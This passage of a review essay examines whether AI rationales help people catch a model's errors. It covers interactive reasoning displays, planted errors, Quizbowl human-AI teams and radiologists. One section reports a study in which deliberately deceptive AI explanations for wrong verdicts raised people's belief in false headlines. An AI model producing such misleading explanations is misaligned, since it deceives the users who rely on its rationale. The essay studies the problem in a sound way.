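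People preferred the version that worked less well for them. With verbal puzzles, they were less satisfied with the graph and found it more demanding. One participant wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." With visual puzzles, they found the graph more engaging and helpful, and spent 28.2 seconds on each question instead of 36.7. The graph seems to have helped with verbal puzzles mainly among people who say they enjoy thinking hard, so it may do little for readers who would rather not check answers.

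### Was it the interaction?

Neither experiment shows that interaction itself helped. Zhou and colleagues changed the layout, colours, summary and controls at the same time. Wang and colleagues kept the content the same, but their graph also shortened and rearranged the text.

Extra time doesn't explain the results. Students with interactive displays took about five to seven seconds less per problem than those with the static trace, and on the verbal puzzles students took equally long with the graph and the text. Showing one step at a time probably isn't the main cause either. The interactive program showed its lines together, and students did about as well with it as with the interactive text, although the two displays differ in other ways.

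Colour alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested made people accept more wrong answers. A better layout is much harder to rule out. Lim and colleagues found that static displays differed by up to 38 points in how often people located a planted error, which is twice the largest gain in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

A fair test of stepping would add the features in stages. One group would see the plain trace, and a second would see the same trace with the new layout, summary and colours but no buttons. A third group would see the steps appear one by one at the pace another participant had chosen, and a fourth would control the pace themselves. Only a difference between the last two groups would show that controlling the pace matters. Half of the solutions should be correct, so that the researchers can measure how well participants tell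 correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The equivalent test for conversation would pair each person who questions the model with someone who reads the finished transcript. Both would see the same answer, rationale and replies, but only one would have chosen the questions. If readers differ as much in their doubts as this view assumes, the people who asked should judge the answers more accurately. Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison with debates and found that judges who took part were no more accurate than judges who read the transcripts. That counts somewhat against the view, though their judges had two opposing debaters to raise objections for them.

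Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, plan a study with some of these controls. They will compare ordinary chat, chat with the raw reasoning, and a workspace in which people can inspect and revise earlier steps, using the same conversations in each. They also plan to remove individual features and to report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. They have no results yet, but they accept that their case would be weaker if a well-matched comparison showed negligible benefit, even if users liked the workspace.

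### Do people use the controls?

An interactive explanation can help as intended only if people interact with it, and there is little data on whether they do. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study used the assistant heavily, averaging 10.9 turns and two resets per MMLU question. Under the time limit on QuALITY, these averages fell to 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets. But the participants were a few carefully chosen people whose job was to find out what the assistant could do.

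Online workers explored less. In 34% of the conversations in Chang and colleagues' study, the person typed something close to the original question, got an answer and submitted it. Everyone had to send at least one message, so the study can't show how many would have asked anything if they hadn't had to. In the Theta experiment, people wrote far fewer follow-up questions when the answer came with a rationale, which suggests that a rationale makes people less likely to ask questions by choice.

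Little is known about how much people use the controls in displays they step through. Wang and colleagues' participants rated the option to open and close branches as the most helpful feature, at 5.66 out of 7, but the paper doesn't report how often they used it. Zhou and colleagues logged every click on their buttons but didn't publish the totals, which would be informative even without a new experiment. If students who hardly used the buttons located errors as well as those who moved back and forth, the layout probably accounts for most of the benefit.

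## Can readers tell a sound rationale from an unsound one?

Much of the disagreement between these views is about whether readers recognise bad reasoning when they see it. A rationale for a wrong answer alerts readers to the error if they notice its flaws, but otherwise makes them more likely to accept the answer. Objections, debates and buttons for stepping through a trace also help only readers who can tell a good point from a bad one.

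Recognising bad reasoning takes several abilities, since a reader has to notice that something is wrong, locate the false claim, and decide whether it affects the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. The model correctly chose velocity over mass, momentum and kinetic energy, but one short version of its rationale relied on the false claim that collisions conserve velocity. Collisions conserve momentum, and the moving cart slows down. The answer is still right because carts that are stuck together must have the same velocity. A reader who finds the mistake but doesn't consider whether it affects the answer may reject a correct answer.

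### More words, more confidence

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people judge answers from the explanations alone. They used 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU for each of two 2023 models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. They chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the probability the model gave it.

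The researchers scored people and models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own probability | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
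| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, the readers' 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, and the models' figures correspond to about 1. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' own information about which answers were doubtful.

In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for this was 0.54 with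 long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. The data favour no difference between the two over a difference by about four to one.

Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the phrases without regard to the model's real confidence, which made the phrases misleading. The result shows that these readers couldn't use the longer texts, but the texts may still have contained something useful. Somebody who knew physics might have found plenty to object to. For example, when GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure about the carts, it suggested they might be moving in different directions, although they were stuck together.

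Readers responded sensibly to the phrases. In the subset of ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's real confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This improvement came from having a reliable label on the answer, not from judging the reasoning. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate in this subset. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

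### Planted errors

People appear far more capable in an experiment by Lim and colleagues, which used arithmetic, factual and logic problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. The researchers added one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, to some of GPT-5's reasoning traces. Each of the 50 students saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and said which step, if any, was wrong.

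| Format | Noticed an error | Located it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning requested | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 26 (58%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Plain chain of steps | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Several chains and a majority vote | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 46 (65%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| List of smaller problems | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
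| Reused solution template | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The percentages for locating the error are lower than the published ones, which exclude readers who named no step. "Noticed" includes the few readers who said they couldn't tell where the error was.

Students noticed 94% of the errors but located only 63%. The format mainly affected whether they could locate an error and hardly affected whether they noticed one. A plain chain of steps did best, although slightly more students preferred a plan. The list of smaller problems was as popular as the plain chain, and it got the most votes for making it easy to see where reasoning went wrong. However, it also had the highest rate of false alarms.

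These differences rest on very few judgements. The gap between the plain chain and the plan in locating errors would be unlikely to arise by chance if it were the only comparison (p is about 0.01), but six formats allow 15 comparisons. Among the formats with about 25 correct traces, the number of false alarms differs by at most three. The mix of problems also differed between formats, because the researchers planted errors in the factual questions only for the list and the template.

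The high rate of noticing probably overstates how well students can spot errors in a single rationale. They saw the same problem six times, so they could compare the versions. A student who read a total of 74 in four versions and 84 in a fifth would know that something was wrong without checking any arithmetic.

Even students who found the faulty step often couldn't say what was wrong with it, picking the correct kind of error only 39% of the time, though some of the options overlapped. Students were much surer that the errors mattered. Whenever they named a faulty step, correctly or not, they were asked whether it affected the final answer, and they said yes 97% of the time.

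### Missing steps and a confident tone

Some flaws are much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one picture of a social situation, a short description, a chain of reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some chains lacked a critical step, some contradicted themselves, some included an invented detail, and some had no planted flaw. The workers said whether the reasoning contained an error.

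This task differs from standard question answering. A verdict counted as "right" if it matched the majority of a dataset's annotators, and a participant could reasonably disagree with them. The table shows how often participants reported an error.

| Reasoning | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

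Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, which makes sense because nothing on the page looks wrong. They were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined chains that six models had written for similar scenarios. But every argument leaves something out, and some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state.

People reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was wrong, but they didn't get better at telling flawed chains from clean ones. For missing steps, d′ fell from about 1.3 to 0.6. It also fell for the other two flaws, though those drops could be due to chance. People seem to have judged the reasoning partly by whether they agreed with the verdict. That is reasonable, since a false conclusion is good evidence of a mistake somewhere, but it makes the rationale less useful for checking the verdict.

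Participants also reported errors less often when the tone was confident. They reported an error 40.5% of the time with phrases like "without doubt" and 50.4% of the time with words like "perhaps". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But their averages appear to include reasoning chains without errors, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Tone hardly changed how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

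A test on AI models suggests that knowing what to look for helps. With a general prompt, a model found 31% of the missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains of reasoning. With a list of possible flaws, it found 79% of the missing steps and still wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. When told to look specifically for missing steps, it found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. Nobody has yet tried the three sets of instructions on people.

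### Reasons that don't support the conclusion

An explanation can also fail because its facts, even if true, don't support the answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether people notice this. In their experiment, 589 people rated how true 20 news headlines were, saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then change their ratings. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdicts, and others also saw explanations by GPT-3.

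One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation for calling the headline true was that the organisation would launch a bus tour with a different name. This reasoning is logically invalid because the tour could be real even if the event was invented.

Wrong verdicts raised people's belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. People believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid, which suggests that some of them noticed the flaw. When the system wrongly labeled a true headline false, the validity of its explanation made no significant difference.

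Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That might help, but spotting invalid arguments would have been a poor way to find wrong verdicts in this experiment, because the researchers made invalid explanations roughly as common for right verdicts as for wrong ones. For example, the system correctly confirmed a headline saying that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland, but its explanation was that he was in Poland in March. A reader who noticed that this argument was invalid would have been wrong to conclude that the headline was false.

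The trivia part of the study is closer to question answering. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), Danry and colleagues report that wrong verdicts strongly changed what people believed about trivia statements. Neither adding an explanation nor the explanation's validity had a significant further effect. People may have known or cared too little about the trivia to question the verdict. At least one item is also mislabeled. The paper lists the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If other items have the same fault, the trivia results mean little.

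### Do planted errors resemble a model's own?

In Lim and colleagues' experiment, readers distinguished flawed from correct reasoning with a d′ of about 2.6. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, they distinguished right from wrong answers with a d′ of only about 0.3. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Lim and colleagues planted errors, while Steyvers and colleagues used the models' own mistakes.

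Planted errors are probably easier to catch than a model's own. Researchers usually plant them in problems that the model can solve, which readers tend to be able to solve too. A model's own errors occur mostly on questions that are hard for it, and readers are more likely to struggle with those as well. An edited step may also be inconsistent with the unedited steps around it, while a model that makes a mistake usually continues from it consistently. Finally, people who know that a study is about finding errors will look for them. In the exam experiment with DeepSeek R1's own traces, which asked only whether the answer was right, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

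Length makes the difference larger. Lim and colleagues' traces had about four steps. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), Lee, Agarwal and colleagues divided 1,260 traces from five models into small steps and found that one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, averaged about 456 per competition maths problem. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which proposes an interactive display for such traces, eight of nine experienced users said they review traces sometimes or often.

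Lee and colleagues also found that most erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces are not used to derive the final answer. The models often correct a recent step or abandon a line of reasoning. This finding is approximate because another model labelled the steps as right or wrong. The students who almost always thought an error affected the answer would therefore often be wrong about a long trace.

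How much an error should count against an answer depends on how often right answers have errors in their reasoning. Suppose the system is right with frequency p, and a reader would find an error in a share a of the rationales for right answers and a share b of those for wrong ones. After finding an error, the chance that the answer is right is

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If a system is right 90% of the time, and a reader finds errors in 10% of the rationales for right answers and 80% of those for wrong ones, then finding an error lowers the chance that the answer is right from 90% to 53%. That is a serious warning, though the answer is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. In long traces, the reader might find errors in the rationales for 50% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Finding an error then lowers the chance only to 83%, so a reader who rejects the answer will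 usually be wrong to do so.

### Does the reader need the model's real reasoning?

Theta's paragraph about Brazil was not faithful, but readers could still check it. Readers can also check a complete proof, which establishes its conclusion even if the author guessed it first. Few rationales are that complete, so a reader usually checks some parts and trusts the rest. If a historian says that she dated a letter by its watermark, a reader who can't examine the watermark still has more reason to believe the date because she examined it. The reader would not have that reason if she had guessed the date and thought of the watermark afterwards. Faithfulness matters in the same way for the parts of a rationale that a reader can't check.

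A plausible argument is evidence for an answer only if such arguments are easier to find for right answers than for wrong ones. When a model writes a post-hoc explanation, the answer is already fixed, and the explanation only has to make it look good. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen even without deliberate instructions, because a model that has produced an answer tends to continue with text that fits it. They compare this to people overrating an option after they have chosen it.

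Lee and colleagues compared the connections between steps in the text of a trace with measurements of which steps influenced later ones inside the model, and the two didn't match. A step that looks decisive to a reader may have had little effect on what the model wrote next. This mismatch makes it harder to predict the model's next mistake from its trace, but it doesn't weaken an argument that the reader has checked in full.

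### Separating the three abilities

An experiment could test the three abilities separately. It would use a current model's answers, half of them wrong, with the model's unedited rationales. Specialists would first mark every flaw in the rationales and decide whether the answer depends on it. They would also plant similar flaws in some of the sound rationales, so the researchers could compare planted errors with natural ones on questions of the same difficulty.

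One group of readers would see only the answers, and a second would also see the rationales. A third would learn whether each rationale contained a flaw, but not where, and a fourth would see the flaws marked. All readers would accept or reject each answer before answering any questions about errors, because those questions would prompt them to look for errors.

If the second group accepted fewer wrong answers than the first without rejecting more right ones, the rationales would be helping readers catch errors. If it accepted more wrong answers, the rationales would be making those answers more convincing. If wrong acceptances fell only in the third group, that would mean readers can find flaws but don't notice them unprompted. If they fell only in the fourth, the difficulty would be locating the flaws. If the fourth group still accepted wrong answers, or rejected right ones because of harmless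 slips, the difficulty would be working out what a flaw means for the answer.

The researchers would need about 385 judgements of wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong answers that people accept. They would need more if each person gave several judgements. An ordinary online study could collect that many. The main expense would be paying specialists to mark the flaws.

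## How much depends on what the reader already knows?

People who know little about a subject have the most to gain from an explanation, but they may also be the least able to see what is wrong with it, so they could trust it too much. Experts can judge an explanation better, but it could still fail to help those who already have an answer and pay little attention to the system's.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, saw signs of both problems. Sixteen users of a business software platform took timed multiple-choice certification questions about it, with an AI assistant available. Three experts never used the assistant. The other four experts mostly used it to double-check their answers, and they were more likely than the rest to recognise and ignore its false statements. Novices used it to learn, typed in questions that closely followed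 the exam's wording, and often missed its mistakes. The analysis included only 13 people, so this is very weak evidence.

A little knowledge may not change much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people used their own knowledge more when they had some, but this knowledge made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the AI. But participants said they fully knew only 2.5% of the claims, so almost none of them were experts. The breakdown by familiarity in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* has the same weakness.

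### A game that measures knowledge

Most of the direct evidence comes from Quizbowl, a trivia game for teams of school and university students. A moderator reads a question aloud, and any player can interrupt by pressing a buzzer. A right answer earns ten points, but interrupting with a wrong one loses the team five points and bars it from answering that question again.

The clues in a quizbowl question run from obscure to obvious. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that begins with an opera whose librettist played one of the characters at the premiere. It ends by asking for the Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. Someone who answers *The Magic Flute* after the first sentence knows far more about opera than someone who needs the last one. When players buzz is therefore some evidence of how much they know, and also of how much risk they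 will take.

The team that answers correctly gets a bonus, three questions on a common theme that its members can discuss before answering.

### Experts and novices with the same aids

In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave players a search program as a teammate. It compared the question with Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions and answered with the subject of the best match. It updated its answer every four words, but the player decided when to buzz and what to say.

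Players could get three kinds of help: a ranked list of ten guesses with scores, snippets from the matching texts as evidence, and highlights on the words shared by the question and those texts. The researchers switched each of these on or off at random for every question. After removing people who had answered very few questions, they had 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 600 from 30 online workers.

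Highlights improved experts' accuracy most, while evidence improved novices' accuracy most. The ranked guesses helped experts less than either highlights or evidence did. Experts gained extra accuracy from seeing highlights and evidence together, but novices did not. For novices, the combined effect of guesses and evidence was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the novices had too much to take in. Experts probably know when they can safely look away from the question.

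The aids also changed when people buzzed. Without them, novices waited much longer than experts, but with them, novices buzzed at about the same point as experts and were less accurate, which suggests that they trusted the program too much. With the aids, experts gave more right answers early but did not buzz significantly earlier overall.

One question was about an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War. Three experts who saw evidence naming Thoreau and describing his night in jail answered "Civil Disobedience" before the question was halfway through, while the earliest right answer without that evidence came 72% of the way through. But experts could also misread evidence. The program correctly guessed Copernicus for a question about a book with a preface by Andreas Osiander, and showed a snippet in which the preface "was not actually by him".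 This supports the guess, since "him" means Copernicus and Osiander wrote the preface, but three experts rejected the guess, perhaps because they saw the word "not" and moved on.

The ranking for novices is uncertain. It comes from a regression with about 200 coefficients, including one for each player and one for each question, and the novices gave only three answers per coefficient. The two groups also played under different conditions, because the experts competed against each other and the novices played alone. Evidence could also reveal the program's answer when the list of guesses was hidden, so it may have helped novices partly by showing them that answer.

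### Choosing explanations for each player

If experts and novices need different help, a system could learn what to show each person. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, built a selector that did this for Quizbowl. It used the player's record, the question and the program's confidence to predict which combination of aids would bring the best score, then updated its predictions after each answer. It chose from 20 combinations, some of which included an "autopilot" that told the player whether to buzz or wait. This time, players always saw the program's guess, which came from a newer model.

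Twenty experts played a tournament of 144 questions, and 20 crowdworkers answered 60 questions alone. A right answer was worth 0.3 points halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end. Experts did best with selected explanations, better than with all the explanations and better than the program alone. Crowdworkers with selected explanations roughly matched the program, and did only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw all the explanations.

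With experts, the selector began by favouring the list of guesses and took about 60 questions to settle on highlights first, then evidence, then guesses. The crowdworkers had finished by then, which may be why they gained less. There were also only about four crowdworkers in each of the five conditions, if the split was even. The score combines speed with accuracy, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that people caught more of the program's errors.

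Feng and Boyd-Graber could not train one selector on both experts and novice crowdworkers, because Quizbowl is too hard for the crowdworkers without help and would be even harder against experts. Their results therefore support adapting explanations to a player, but they aren't evidence of any particular difference between experts and novices.

### Twenty-three players and sixteen AI agents

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied experts in much more detail. In its two tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI agents as teammates. Outside participants had built the 16 agents from models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to learn from experience which to trust.

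On bonus questions, a team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw an answer from each of its two agents, with a confidence figure and a short explanation, and gave a final answer. One team was asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and said nitrogen. One agent, RodeRunner, reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other, Magicarp, answered nitrogen with 87% confidence, and the team stayed with nitrogen.

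The tournaments produced 1,440 such decisions.

| Answer to the bonus question | Right |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent's answer every time | 77.6% |
| Best of the team's and both agents' answers | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The final answers were better than those the team or an agent gave alone, and better than a perfect choice between the two agents' answers. They also slightly beat a perfect choice among all three answers, because teams sometimes found a right answer that neither they nor the agents had given before. This is strong complementary performance, but Gor and colleagues had commissioned questions to suit it, some aimed at the weaknesses of AI and others at those of people. Every team also saw answers, confidence figures and explanations together, so we can't tell from the experiment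 how much the explanations contributed.

The next table gives the rates of two kinds of error. The left-hand figures are the share of cases in which a team was wrong and failed to adopt an agent's correct answer, and the right-hand figures are the share in which a team gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

| Situation | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
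| Team confident | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Team unsure | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |
| An agent agreed with the team's first answer | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| No agent agreed with it | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

The teams' overall rates were almost perfect, but most of the cases were easy. A team with no good answer of its own loses nothing by adopting an agent's, and a team that is right is unlikely to change its mind when an agent agrees. In the hard cases, teams that were confident but wrong rejected a right answer about one time in six. In the 31 cases where one agent repeated the team's mistake and the other corrected it, teams usually kept the mistake, which accounted for about 20 of the 39 missed opportunities.

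(The denominators don't fit the rest of the data. If teams were right at first on 42.8% of 1,440 questions, they were right on about 616 and wrong on about 824, so there can't have been 666 cases of the one kind and 998 of the other. The rates are therefore approximate.)

These results partly support the worry about experts. Experts do ignore good advice, but mainly when they are confident or have an ally. Gor and colleagues also report that the strongest teams tended to rely too little on the agents and weak teams too much, though nine teams are too few to establish a pattern.

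Something similar happened on the buzzer questions, where an agent could answer by itself unless its team had muted it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. The other, a strong team, muted its agents too readily and lost their correct answers.

Teams improved with practice. When the agents disagreed, the share of cases in which a team picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Some of this increase may be due to weaker teams dropping out before the playoffs, but players also had time to learn each agent's tendencies, unlike a reader who sees eight answers from Theta.

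### How often did explanations decide?

One of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched the recordings and noted what teams relied on when they revised an answer. Teams relied on agreement between the two agents in 54.8% of revisions and on their own knowledge in 35.0%. They relied on explanations in only 4.4%, confidence figures in 2.2%, and an agent's reputation in 2.0%. The rest of the revisions seemed random.

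The same paper gives a more detailed breakdown of 682 revisions in which the team had a real choice and at least one available answer was right. Teams relied on an explanation to decide about 30 of them. Explanations had little to settle when the agents agreed, so the 307 cases of disagreement are a fairer test, and teams relied on an explanation in 9.8% of those. Teams that relied on an explanation were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 90.9% for those that relied on their own knowledge and 54.5% for the few that relied on confidence.

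Agreement between agents scored 100%, but mostly because of how the researchers selected the cases. They left out questions that the team and both agents all got wrong, so a team that followed two agreeing agents could be wrong only if it gave up a correct answer.

The 4.4% figure probably understates the influence of explanations, because players mention only some of their reasons and an explanation can remind a player of a fact that then counts as their own knowledge. Still, the online workers in Bansal and colleagues' law school experiment, a very different group, also rarely said they had used the explanations to check the AI.

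### What is right and what convinces

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the explanation came with a right answer and whether players chose it.

GPT-4o's ratings of how well an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted with 76% accuracy whether the answer was right, and its ratings of coherence did so with 72% accuracy. These ratings did little to predict what players chose. Quotation marks in the explanation predicted their choice with 70% accuracy, similarity in meaning to the question with 66%, and shared words with 63%. Whether the explanation cited specific clues as evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both the answer's correctness and the players' choices.

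GPT-4o may have known many of the answers, and a rater who knows that an answer is wrong will easily find that its explanation misunderstands the question. The players did not have this advantage, so the results don't necessarily show that even experts judge explanations by their surface. The percentages also have different baselines. Predicting that every answer was right would have scored about 59%, while guessing which of two explanations a player chose would be right half the time.

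Players may also have had good reasons to like quotations. In one case, Magicarp agreed with the team at 95% confidence and another agent disagreed at 80%. A player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because the citation used the text of the question, and the team switched to the correct answer.

Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues. This is the paper's most practical finding, but it is a correlation, as they acknowledge. The citations were not randomly assigned, so agents that cite clues may be better overall, and questions with clues worth citing may be easier.

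In a randomised experiment with experts, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and a scan (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Those who read step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

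Some of that gain may come from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6%. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists correct the model's errors. Expertise also gave radiologists little protection when GPT-4 provided a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. They followed a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time when its explanation was wrong too.

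### Would crowdworkers do the same?

The Quizbowl players' skill at choosing between agents probably won't transfer to the typical participant in these experiments. The players based over a third of the revisions on their own knowledge, which a crowdworker facing the same question would often lack. They also had up to two human teammates who might remember a fact or object to a bad argument, whereas a crowdworker reads alone. A crowdworker may also mainly want to finish, while the players came because they love the game.

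Underreliance should be less common among crowdworkers, because it occurred mostly among teams that were sure of a wrong answer. Overreliance should be more common, because unsure teams gave up right answers more often than confident teams did, although there were only 34 such cases.

Anyone can notice that two systems agree, so crowdworkers could use that cue as easily as experts. But how much it is worth depends on the kind of question. The tournament's figures imply that both agents were right on 41.2% of questions (twice 59.4%, minus 77.6%) and both wrong on 22.4%. In trivia, two wrong agents will often name different things. If they gave the same wrong answer in a quarter of those cases, the chance that a shared answer was right would be

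41.2 ÷ (41.2 + 5.6) = 88%

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong agents always agree. With the same rates, the chance would be

41.2 ÷ (41.2 + 22.4) = 65%

which is barely better than trusting one agent. People who learned in a trivia game to follow agreement would be badly prepared for questions like the one about Brazil.

Quoting the question in an explanation might be the most useful practice to carry over, because readers can check a quotation with little effort or knowledge. But a crowdworker may be unable to tell whether the quoted clue supports the answer, and quotation marks attracted even the experts.

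### Crossing expertise with explanations

To test whether knowledge changes the effect of explanations, researchers need to give people with more and less knowledge the same explanations under the same conditions. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) came close, though its task was judging whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. It compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online workers. Both groups saw GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with a written reason, highlights or both. The verdicts were right 80% of the time. The d′ values below are calculated from the published error rates.

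| Group and display | Wrong verdicts followed | Right verdicts rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict alone | 66.0% | 20.6% | 0.41 |
| Tutors, written reason | 75.0% | 15.6% | 0.34 |
| Online workers, verdict alone | 75.5% | 13.4% | 0.42 |
| Online workers, written reason | 79.7% | 11.5% | 0.37 |

Written reasons made both the tutors and the online workers accept more of the AI's verdicts, right and wrong, without making either group better at telling them apart. We can't conclude from this that expertise doesn't help, because the tutors were no better at the task to begin with. Working alone, they judged 69.6% of cases correctly, compared with 71.4% for the online workers. The tutors were more inclined to overrule the AI, but despite their job, they didn't have more of the knowledge that the task required.

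A better experiment would measure what people know about the actual questions before they see any AI output. Novices and experts should answer the same questions for the same pay, alone and without competition. Quizbowl's early clues would be too hard for novices, so the questions should range from ones that most people can answer to ones that only specialists can. The system's answers must also stay the same whichever explanation accompanies them, unlike the diagnoses in the radiology experiment. To test the finding about clues, researchers could write two versions of each explanation that make the same argument, only one of which quotes the question.

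Such an experiment has to be large. Suppose an explanation cuts experts' acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 40% and does nothing for novices. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 780 judgements of wrong answers from each group with the explanation and as many without it, or roughly 3,100 in all. If each person judged ten wrong answers, it would need at least 150 experts, whereas the Quizbowl studies had between 20 and 30.

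It may be easier to use people who are experts in one subject and novices in another. A chemist and a historian could each judge answers in both fields, so that differences in motivation and general ability would largely cancel out. Researchers could also teach a random half of the participants the relevant facts an hour beforehand. Newly learned facts are a poor substitute for years of experience, but if a rationale helped only the participants who had been taught the facts catch more errors, the difference between the groups would have to come from what they knew.
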